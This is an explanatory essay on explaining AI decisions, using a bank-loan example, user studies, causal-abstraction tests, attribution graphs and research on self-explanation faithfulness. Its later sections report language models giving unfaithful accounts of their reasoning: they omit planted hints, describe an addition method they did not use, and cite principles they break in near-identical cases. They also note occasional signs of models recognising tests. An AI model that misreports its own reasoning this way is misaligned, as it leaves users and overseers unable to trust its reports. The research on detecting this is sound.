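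Participants watched four short videos and predicted what the car would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. People who had the decision tree made significantly more correct predictions than people who had either text, but people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen a format that helped people less in predicting the car's behaviour.

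The tree may have worked better because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the rest, while someone reading a paragraph has to find the relevant sentence. This tree had only three levels of questions, and a much larger one might lose its advantage. The bank's rule is even simpler, and the four-row table in the first section already lets a reader find her case and see what would change the answer.

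John-Mathews's experiment with refused credit also measured understanding directly, and there too, people who saw the full points system made the best predictions. So the evidence favours stating rules in full when they are short enough, even if people say they would be happier with less detail.

### Fitting the explanation to its reader

Long explanations suit some readers and situations better than others. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues asked 698 people in the United States to imagine one of six situations, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each person ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. One listed all the causes, one was a counterfactual, and the others compared the case with someone else's or with the person's own past.

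Overall, the complete explanation ranked highest for every quality, including trust and usefulness. But for the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. Short explanations therefore seem to appeal more when people want to know what went wrong or what to change.

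These rankings measure only which explanations participants liked, because participants ranked how understandable each one seemed and nobody tested what they had understood. Their comments also suggest that they liked explanations that confirmed what they already believed. About 19% justified their rankings by mentioning a particular factor they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, some were sure that income or employment was what mattered.

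This is a problem for any system that selects causes to please its readers. A bank that did this might cite income whenever it had played any part in a decision, however small, because applicants expect income to matter. Applicants would find the explanation more convincing but learn less about the decision.

### Does agreement lead to misplaced trust?

Explanations can make people follow an AI system even when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023) cites several studies in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept wrong predictions than people who saw only the predictions. One suggested reason is that people who don't examine an explanation closely take its presence as a sign that the system is trustworthy. People may also decide that accepting the answer takes less effort than checking the explanation.

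Lai and colleagues tested whether selecting the causes that people consider relevant would make this better or worse. They trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using only 200 examples so that it would make mistakes. A standard tool highlighted up to ten words that had influenced each prediction. The selection then worked as follows:

1. People looked at the highlighted words in ten reviews and marked which ones they considered relevant.
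2. A second program learned from these answers to predict which words people would consider relevant in new reviews.
3. It greyed out the other highlighted words but left them visible.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, one group saw the ordinary highlighting. People in the other two groups either marked highlighted words or wrote down words of their own, and each then saw explanations fitted to their own answers. In the second, with 161 people, the selection came from the majority view of earlier participants. The clearest result came from a part of the second experiment in which each person judged a random selection of 20 reviews:

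| | Ordinary highlighting | Selected highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Here, choosing causes that people found sensible made them less willing to accept wrong answers. When the model was wrong, it had often relied on words such as "this" and "to". The selection greyed those out, so a larger share of the remaining words pointed to the correct answer (43.5% instead of 35.9%), and readers could see that these words didn't support the prediction.

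The model was wrong about half of the reviews in this test because the researchers had included extra reviews that it got wrong. On ordinary reviews, it was right 85.2% of the time. If people had accepted its correct and incorrect predictions on ordinary reviews at the same rates as in the test, their accuracy would have risen from about 88% to 91%, a gain of three percentage points instead of seven.

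There was also no benefit in either experiment when everyone judged the same 20 reviews. Accuracy on those reviews was slightly lower with some of the selected explanations, though not significantly. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an unrepresentative sample, since two of the reviews accounted for a large share of the mistakes. They may be right, but the only favourable evidence is still one comparison with about 40 people in each group.

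People rated the AI as more useful only in the first experiment, where they had chosen the words themselves, but their decisions didn't improve. In the second, they made better decisions on the random reviews but didn't find the AI any more useful. Having a say in the explanation seems to have made people feel better about the system, while a good selection of words helped them catch its mistakes.

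The method also relied on people being able to recognise a positive review. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work if the people choosing the causes knew little about the task. For example, a loan officer might mark postcodes as irrelevant. If the bank's model used postcodes, a program that removed causes marked irrelevant would hide information that someone checking for discrimination needed. Greying out those causes is safer because the information stays on the page.

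Lai and colleagues therefore propose different criteria for different readers. A loan officer would see the causes relevant to assessing an application, an engineer looking for faults would see the surprising ones, and an applicant would see the ones she can change. For someone checking for bias, the most relevant causes would be race, gender and anything closely linked to them. Each account would be true but partial, so every reader needs a way to see the rest.

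### Short answers that expand on request

A layered explanation starts with a short answer and lets the reader ask for more. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of an AI system's training data. Some people received the details all at once, and others opened them step by step. The step-by-step group took in significantly more information but reported about as much mental effort as people who read only summaries.

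Showing people all the details at once did not consistently help them criticise the system better than a summary did, apparently because it overloaded them. People preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them, but their comfort was a poor guide to whether they had enough information.

Layers of explanation help only people who open them. In the music study, Kulesza and colleagues found that participants consulted the explanation of the current song for almost every recommendation. Only the two groups with highly complete explanations had the overview of the whole process, and participants in those groups looked at it about once on average. Half of those who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet, though they may simply have been more curious.

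Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people move from a specific example to the general process, and perhaps updating the overview to attract attention. They also cite a study by Bunt and colleagues, in which people who couldn't control a system's reasoning had very little interest in any explanation. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read an explanation than someone listening to a song, but the bank can't assume that she will read it.

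The first layer therefore has to make sense by itself. For Ana, it could read: "We refuse large loans to people with a missed payment on record. Our records show one for you, and we would approve a smaller loan." This gives her the rule, both causes and something she can do. The next layer could give the date of the missed payment, the name of the lender that reported it and the exact amount above which a loan counts as large.

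A detail can safely go in a lower layer if the person who needs it will know to look for it. If Ana doesn't remember missing a payment, she will want to know which one the bank means, and she can open the next layer to find out. But if the first layer mentioned only the missed payment, she would have no reason to look for an offer of a smaller loan in the next one.

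## Should an explanation cite inputs, mechanisms or goals?

So far, every version of Ana's letter has explained the refusal by facts in her file. The bank could also explain it by what happened inside its model, or by what the bank was trying to achieve. The *level of description* is the kind of terms an explanation uses for a cause. Explanations at several levels can all be true:

| Level | Explanation of Ana's refusal |
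|---|---|
| Inputs | Our records show a missed payment, and you asked for a large loan. |
| Internal computations | One part of the model detected the missed payment, another detected the large loan, and a later part combined the two. |
| Goals | We try to avoid loans that people are unlikely to repay. |

Ana can use the inputs to plan her next application. An engineer repairing the model needs to know about its internal computations, and someone who thinks the rule is unfair will want to know what the bank hoped to gain from it.

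### How specific should a cause be?

An explanation that cites only inputs can still describe them in more or less detail. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning neither too narrow nor too broad. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. It would be just as wrong to say that she pecked because the target had a colour, since she doesn't peck at targets of other colours.

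Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, treats this as a matter of degree. On his version, a causal claim can go wrong by implying a dependence that doesn't exist, as "any colour" does, or by omitting a real one, as "scarlet" does. A claim that omits a dependence can still be true. For example, Woodward agrees with Shapiro and Sober, two critics of proportionality, that if a formula gives 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, X's being 3 can have caused the result to be 6.

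Suppose Ana asked for 14,000 euros and the bank counts anything over 10,000 as large. By this test, citing the exact sum is too specific and "You asked for a loan" is too general, but "You asked for more than 10,000 euros" is proportional.

The exact sum is still worth mentioning if the letter also states the limit. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock imagines a 32-pound picture falling off a hook that holds up to 20 pounds. An explanation that gives both the picture's weight and the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls leaves nothing out. The exact weight also helps answer other questions, such as whether a 40-pound hook would hold the picture. Similarly, Ana can work out how much less to ask for if the letter reads, "You asked for 14,000 euros, and our limit for people with a missed payment is 10,000."

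Woodward accepts this but points out that we still have to decide how much detail is enough. The pressure of a thin gas depends almost entirely on quantities such as its temperature and volume, so an explanation that gives those doesn't need the positions of the molecules. For the same reason, the bank can leave the electronics of its computers out of Ana's letter.

A more serious objection is that the test depends on which variables we start with. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, examines Woodward's earlier definition, which requires a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the effect. If the target can only be scarlet or cyan, the match is perfect, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the definition gives no reason to prefer "red".

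If we require the variable's values to cover every possibility, the theory favours a broader cause than "red". Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated part of her brain. The most complete cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", and no scientist would explain a peck like that. Franklin-Hall concludes that the theory needs stricter limits on what counts as a good variable.

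The long list seems the easier problem. Someone can tickle Sophie whatever colour the target is, so by Franklin-Hall's own distinction, tickling and colour are separate causes rather than two descriptions of one cause. But the general point still holds. A program that compares Ana's request for 14,000 euros only with a request for 5,000 can't find that the limit is 10,000.

People may also want less detail than proportionality calls for. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, note that we say "smoking causes lung cancer" without mentioning the brand of cigarette. Even if one brand were slightly more dangerous, someone who had decided not to smoke would gain nothing from knowing which. They argue that how much detail we can leave out depends on our aims, which Woodward had hoped to keep out of the definition of proportionality. Their argument is persuasive for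 explanations addressed to a particular person. If the bank's limit were 10,050 euros at a few branches, most applicants would lose nothing by hearing only "10,000", but the missing detail would matter to someone who needed 10,030.

### Testing a description of a network's insides

Rule A came with the variables M and L, but a neural network has no such list. It contains many numbers that change with each input, and anyone explaining its mechanism has to propose what some of them stand for. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, circuits describe how components work together, whereas studies of single features describe each feature in isolation. In the 1990s, researchers instead grouped the internal states of some networks into a few types and described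 the network as a simple machine that moves between them.

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test such proposals. A simple algorithm counts as a true description of a network if changing something in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

Suppose the bank replaces Rule A with a network that gives the same answers, and an engineer suspects that a certain group of units records whether the applicant missed a payment. She can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which moves part of the network's activity from one run to another:

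1. She gives the network Ana's application from last month (missed payment, small loan) and records the activity of the group.
2. She gives it the sister's application (clean record, large loan), but replaces the group's activity with the recorded activity.
3. She makes the matching change in Rule A, taking M = 1 from Ana's application and keeping L = 1 from her sister's. Rule A now gives a refusal.
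4. She checks whether the network also refuses.

The network approved both original applications, so a refusal after the swap would be good evidence that the group records missed payments. If the group recorded the size of the loan instead, the swap would give the sister a small loan, and the network would approve it.

The engineer then repeats the test with other pairs. The share of results that match is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. With four types of applicant, there are 16 ordered pairs, including pairs of the same type:

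| What the group of units records | Matching results out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Whether the applicant missed a payment | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the decision | 12 |
| Whether the loan is large | 10 |

A group that has nothing to do with the decision still scores 75%, because most swaps wouldn't change Rule A's answer. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know what an irrelevant group would score.

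In real networks, one unit often serves several functions, and one piece of information may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply a mathematical map to the activity before they swap part of it, then convert the result back. They usually allow only linear maps because they assume the network stores each piece of information along particular directions in its activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, when any map at all is allowed, every network fits every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can identify the network's input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activity that makes the network give that answer, so we credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

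They also showed this in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, which requires working out who receives it. With flexible maps, the accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights instead of trained ones. These models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm.

One reply is to keep the maps simple. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the simplest map that works may indicate how far a network has learned an algorithm. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

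Several descriptions can also pass much stricter tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical tasks, so that they could check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes. A program could compute this by checking that at least one input is yes and that they aren't both yes. It could also check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to do XOR perfectly, and found that:

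- several different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error;
- the units in a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation;
- two different algorithms both passed the interchange test perfectly;
- each algorithm passed in more than one place in the network.

They suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control what the network does. People who do want one could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Any description that correctly predicts which applications the bank would approve is good enough for Ana. An engineer who plans to remove some units needs more, because two circuits that give the same predictions for every applicant may give different predictions about what happens when she removes those units.

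A network may also do the same task in different ways on different occasions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with different versions of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one version may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. The researchers propose grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly, then finding a circuit for each group. The groups are hypotheses, which they test by checking how well each group's circuit works on the other groups' examples. If the bank's network had two ways of reaching a refusal, an accurate account of how it usually refuses people could be wrong in Ana's case.

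### What an attribution graph keeps

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one particular output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They build a graph in four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that transform information at each word. It does this with a large number of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.
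2. They run the model on a prompt. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add a correction, which appears in the graph as an "error". They also fix the model's attention, which determines the words it draws information from, as it was in the original run.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output, and draw these effects as arrows.
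4. They prune the graph. They work out how much each feature influences the output along all its paths and, by default, keep the most influential ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then remove weak arrows in the same way.

Pruning is a form of causal selection based only on size of influence. It can keep a feature that every reader would take for granted, like the oxygen in a fire, and drop a weaker one that would have surprised them. People then make further selections when they group similar features by hand and name the groups.

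The graph leaves out much of the computation. The researchers hold attention fixed, so the graph shows what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why it attended to that word. The errors are unexplained parts of the computation. The second network may also reach the same result as the original model in a different way, so the researchers check important steps by changing the matching activity in the original. They wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts.

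One of these examples is the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, using features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

A foil would determine which path we cite. We would cite the last digits to explain why the model answered 95 rather than 94, and the estimate to explain why it answered 95 rather than 85. Proportionality also helps. "It was adding 36 and 59" is too narrow an explanation of the final 5, because the last-digit path would also produce a final 5 for 46 + 79.

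When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This justifies the answer but doesn't match the two paths in the graph. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and learned separately to do sums without writing out the steps. This is a single example, so measuring how often such mismatches occur would take other kinds of experiment.

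The schoolbook method correctly describes the mechanism only if some activity in the model represents the carried 1 and removing that activity lowers the answer by ten. The proof by Sutter and colleagues suggests that someone could make even this method appear to fit by using an unrestricted map. The two-path account is more believable because it came from features that people could interpret without already having that account in mind.

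### When an explanation by goals works

People often explain a thing by its purpose. We can say that a knife is sharp because someone honed it, or because it is for cutting. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) calls the first explanation mechanistic and the second teleological, and tests whether the two kinds lead people to judge causes differently.

In one of her stories, Alice throws a ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob pulls the power cord, which would stop the music from starting, but Carol steps on the cord and keeps it plugged in. This is double prevention, as in the story of the conveyor belt and the scanner. Sixty-four people each read one version of this story or of a similar one about an office order. They rated Alice and Carol about equally as causes of the music when both acted on purpose, but rated Alice significantly higher when both acted by accident, apparently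 because only her ball touched the stereo.

Lombrozo found a weaker form of this pattern in cases that involved no intentions. She told 192 people about either shrimp or furniture that reflected ultraviolet light because of a similar chain of chemicals. Some also learned that the reflection served a purpose, such as helping the shrimp control its temperature. This raised ratings of the chemical corresponding to Carol, but not of the one corresponding to Alice.

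When people see an outcome as a goal, they care less about the physical process that produces it. This can affect what they learn from an explanation. In an earlier study by Lombrozo, people read about an animal whose diet of blueberries turns its feathers blue, which attracts mates. People who explained the blue feathers by the need to attract mates later gave less weight to diet when they judged whether an animal belonged to the same kind.

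In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people each watched seven short traffic animations from a set of 14 and wrote about the behaviour of a blue car. Half were told that the car drove itself. For each animation, they described what the car did, then explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, but not the descriptions.

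Raters preferred explanations that mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The degree to which an answer seemed to mention these was the best predictor of its rated quality and of how much it helped people judge when to trust the car. Even when writers only had to describe what the car did, 38% of their answers contained words that express purpose, such as "waited to". Writers who believed the car drove itself mentioned goals as much as the others did.

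But goals had no advantage over mechanisms when the researchers grouped the answers by the question each writer was asked. Compared with counterfactual answers, answers to the question about goals scored slightly higher, by an estimated 0.09, and so did answers to the question about influences, by 0.10. In one animation, a car turns right and stops for pedestrians. A typical good answer about its goals mentioned keeping the pedestrians safe and scored 4.8 out of 5, while one about influences mentioned the pedestrians and the sharp turn and scored 4.78. People also often mix the two, and 73% of the rated answers combined at least two kinds of explanation.

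The comparison also put counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage, because the writers had to think of changes to the scene that would alter the car's behaviour and were never asked to explain what it had done. No driving software controlled the animated cars, so the explanations could not be checked against a real mechanism. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only which explanations people liked, and did not test whether citing goals helps anyone predict what a car will do.

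Citing a goal helps when it lets us predict what a system will do if circumstances change. Lombrozo takes a useful comparison from the psychologist William James, in which Romeo moves towards Juliet as iron filings move towards a magnet. If someone builds a wall, Romeo climbs over it or finds a way round, but filings behind a card just press against it. Knowing Romeo's goal helps us predict this, while assuming that the filings want to reach the magnet would wrongly lead us to expect them to go round the card. We can test an AI system by blocking its usual route and seeing whether it finds another route to the same end.

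The bank's model would fail this test. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment asks for a large loan and offers to deposit the full amount as security. If the model were pursuing the bank's goal of avoiding losses, it would approve her. But Rule A ignores deposits, so the model refuses her. The goal explains why the bank adopted the rule, but the rule better predicts what the model will do.

A system's goal often explains what it does when it works, but we need mechanisms to explain how it fails. The coding agent that got the discount wrong needs both kinds of explanation. Its goal was to add the discount, so if one of its tests had failed, it would probably have changed the code and tried again. But someone who knew only that goal would also have expected a customer who spent exactly 100 euros to get the discount. To explain why she didn't, we have to cite the agent's misreading at step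 3.

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes a way to attribute goals from behaviour alone. A program uses records of a vehicle's driving to estimate how likely the vehicle is to take each action in each situation, and what each action leads to. It then calculates the probability that the vehicle will do something desirable, such as stop for a pedestrian. This probability is the vehicle's "intention", and a rise in it can explain an action. For example, the vehicle stopped because stopping made it more likely to avoid a collision.

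A high intention can be misleading, because the result may be likely whatever the vehicle does. Montese therefore proposes comparing it with the highest probability the vehicle could reach by always choosing the best action. Suppose two vehicles each have a 45% chance of letting a pedestrian cross. If the highest possible chance is 50% for the first and 90% for the second, only the first is acting as though its goal were to let the pedestrian cross. The method is also meant to cover conflicts between goals, such as when a car abandons a lane change to avoid a crash, but that work is still in progress.

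Montese doubts that explanations by goals will be as reliable for agents built on language models, because these models learn to predict the next word rather than what language means. But the training task alone doesn't settle this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also began by learning to predict text and developed paths that work out sums. How a particular agent responds to obstacles is better evidence of whether it pursues a goal.

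Citing goals can also hide who is responsible. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe a crash as if the car had made a human choice, drawing attention away from its designers. "The system wanted to protect the bank" would have the same effect in Ana's letter. "We set this rule because we want to avoid loans that people may not repay" gives the same goal but makes clear that it is the bank's.

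## Do language models cite the causes that moved them?

In every letter so far, whoever wrote to Ana knew which rule the bank used. Suppose the bank now has a language model make the decisions and write the letters. Each letter is then a *self-explanation*, a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. That account may not match what produced the decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method for a sum it had worked out another way. Researchers study how often such mismatches happen by comparing models' explanations with what the models do when the input changes.

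Self-explanations come in two forms. A model writes *chain-of-thought reasoning* before it answers, so the reasoning can influence the answer, and a *post-hoc explanation* after the answer is fixed.

### Three ways to fail

Assume the language model still follows Rule A. Its explanations could go wrong in three ways:

- *Citing something that had no effect.* The model blames Ana's irregular income, which played no part in the decision.
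- *Omitting something decisive.* "You missed a payment" is true, but it leaves out the size of the loan, and the model would have approved a smaller one.
- *Giving a reason that fits this case but not similar ones.* The model tells Ana that it never lends to people with a missed payment, although it approved her last month with the same record.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an example of the third failure. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle supports the first choice, so nobody could have caught the problem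 from that case alone.

Every explanation omits causes, so an omission isn't a failure in itself. One test of whether an omission is misleading is whether learning the missing cause would change the hearer's predictions. Ana's letter can leave out the data centre's power supply, because knowing about it wouldn't change what she expects the bank to decide. But if the letter leaves out the size of the loan, she may expect the bank to refuse a small loan as well.

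Which causes an explanation should cite depends on who is reading it and which cases that reader needs to predict. If Ana already knows that the missed payment only matters for large loans, the letter needn't tell her. An engineer planning for power cuts needs to know about the power supply. Anyone who tests explanations this way therefore has to choose a reader and a set of cases, and both choices affect the results.

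### Planting a hint

The easiest way to know what caused an answer is to add the cause yourself. A researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when it sees the hint, the hint was decisive. Reasoning that leaves out the hint is misleading, because a reader would expect the model to give the same answer without it.

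Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length before answering, and reported the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

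Later work also found low rates. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A second model read its reasoning to judge whether a hint had changed the answer, and caught only 12% of the cases where one had. This figure measures what a reader could detect, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's count of mentions.

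Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models ignore hints more often, and researchers then have no influence to look for in the reasoning. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's 2025 document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. However, the hints that Hase and Potts used for training still changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time.

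### Editing the input

Researchers can also edit something already in the question. If the answer changes, the explanation should have mentioned what they edited. For Ana, we could replace the large loan with a small one and, if the model then approves her, check whether her original letter mentioned the amount.

Changing one thing at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. Under Rule B, a missed payment is enough for a refusal, but this method would count "You missed a payment" as citing something that had no effect. The remedy is again to test combinations of changes.

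The edits themselves can make a test unreliable. Some earlier tests inserted random words, which made the questions unlike those a model would normally see. Mayne and colleagues applied a more careful method, which edits whole concepts, to descriptions of breast cancer patients and found that it produced medically inconsistent descriptions. A model's responses to such descriptions are weak evidence of how it judges real patients.

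### Predicting other answers

Mayne and colleagues' own test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is simulatability, with other language models as the observers. The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
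3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first model's answer to the original one. It predicts the answer to the other case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They then calculate *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

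The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so NSG is the fraction of the possible improvement achieved with the explanation. NSG is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if it lowers accuracy.

The earlier figures for Rule A show that a true but partial explanation can make a reader's predictions worse. Suppose a reader with no explanation guesses that the bank approves everyone, which is right for 960 of every 1,000 applicants. Stating the full rule corrects the other 40 guesses, so the NSG is 1. If the letter mentions only the missed payment and she concludes that the bank refuses everyone who has missed one, she gets 940 right and the NSG is −20/40, or −0.5. If it mentions only the large loan and she concludes that the bank refuses everyone who asks for one, she gets 640 right and the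 NSG is −8.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The table shows a selection of their results, averaged over five predictors. The last column gives the share of explanations that the researchers call "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
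|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average, and the best removed about a third of their errors. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. The highest NSG, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and these trends give no strong reason to expect more capable successors to explain themselves much better.

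NSG varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from several small models made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. But Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above what the explanations achieved.

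An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it. The figures may therefore include explanations that failed to correct a mistake but did not cause it.

Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted income, misleading explanations were more common if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if the person differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they used the facts most relevant to the task. This doesn't rule out that models in other settings conceal the influence of race or sex, which their training discourages them from citing, and the dilemma about the four men and four women shows a failure involving sex.

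For the Qwen 3 models, predictors did better with the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, than with the chain-of-thought reasoning, which averaged 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest this was because the models were asked to name the important features only in the explanations, and because the relevant points were harder to find in the longer text.

### Do models know something about themselves?

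Mayne and colleagues tested whether another model could have written an equally helpful explanation from the case and the answer alone. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

Self-explanations did better in all five families. The difference in NSG ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time in the job, while Sonnet cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers switched to an employee with more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

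Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged self-knowledge*, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Part of the advantage could come from the model reading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had a small advantage. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off had a larger advantage, 8.9 points over explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

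Averaged over each family, however, the advantage of self-explanations is small. Outsiders' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG of self-explanations. Predictors were wrong about 28% of the time without an explanation, and the largest difference for any family was 4.3% of those errors, or roughly one more correct prediction in 100. Any capable model that saw the case and the answer could therefore provide most of what made the explanations useful.

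Without explanations, the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation that only suggested which features mattered in general could have achieved some of this reduction without drawing on anything particular to the model.

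### Can a predictive explanation be wrong about the process?

Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of addition would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The account would score highly on simulatability even though it misdescribes how the model adds. So passing a prediction test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

The problem is worse when causes are correlated. Suppose the bank's language model ignores payment records and refuses large loans to people from one postcode, where nearly everyone who has missed a payment lives. A letter citing the missed payment would give the wrong cause but still predict most decisions correctly. Testing with real cases, which Mayne and colleagues use to avoid impossible ones, would seldom expose the error, because few real applicants live in that postcode without having missed a payment. Changing only the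 postcode on an application would expose it. The two kinds of test catch different errors, so a bank would want both.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Ana wants to know what to ask for next time, and a letter that lets her predict the answer is enough for that. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcode, and so does anyone who wants to know how a model will behave in circumstances the tests didn't include. Mayne and colleagues point out that their models had no obvious reason to hide anything, and leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did. They also occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised it was being tested.

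Failing the test is more decisive than passing it. If a model cites a principle and then violates it in a nearly identical case, as GPT-5.2 did, its explanation left something out, whatever process produced its answers. The main exception is a model that answers partly at random, but even then a fully faithful explanation would mention the uncertainty, and Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did.

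### People gain less than models

These experiments used language models as predictors, not people like Ana. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked the predictors for a model's likely answer to a variant of each question.

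| Reader | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 30 to 32 percentage points |
| Stronger language model | 15 to 16 percentage points |
| 28 people | 2 percentage points |

The accuracy of people's predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence in them rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The same gap between impression and performance appeared in studies of how much detail to give.

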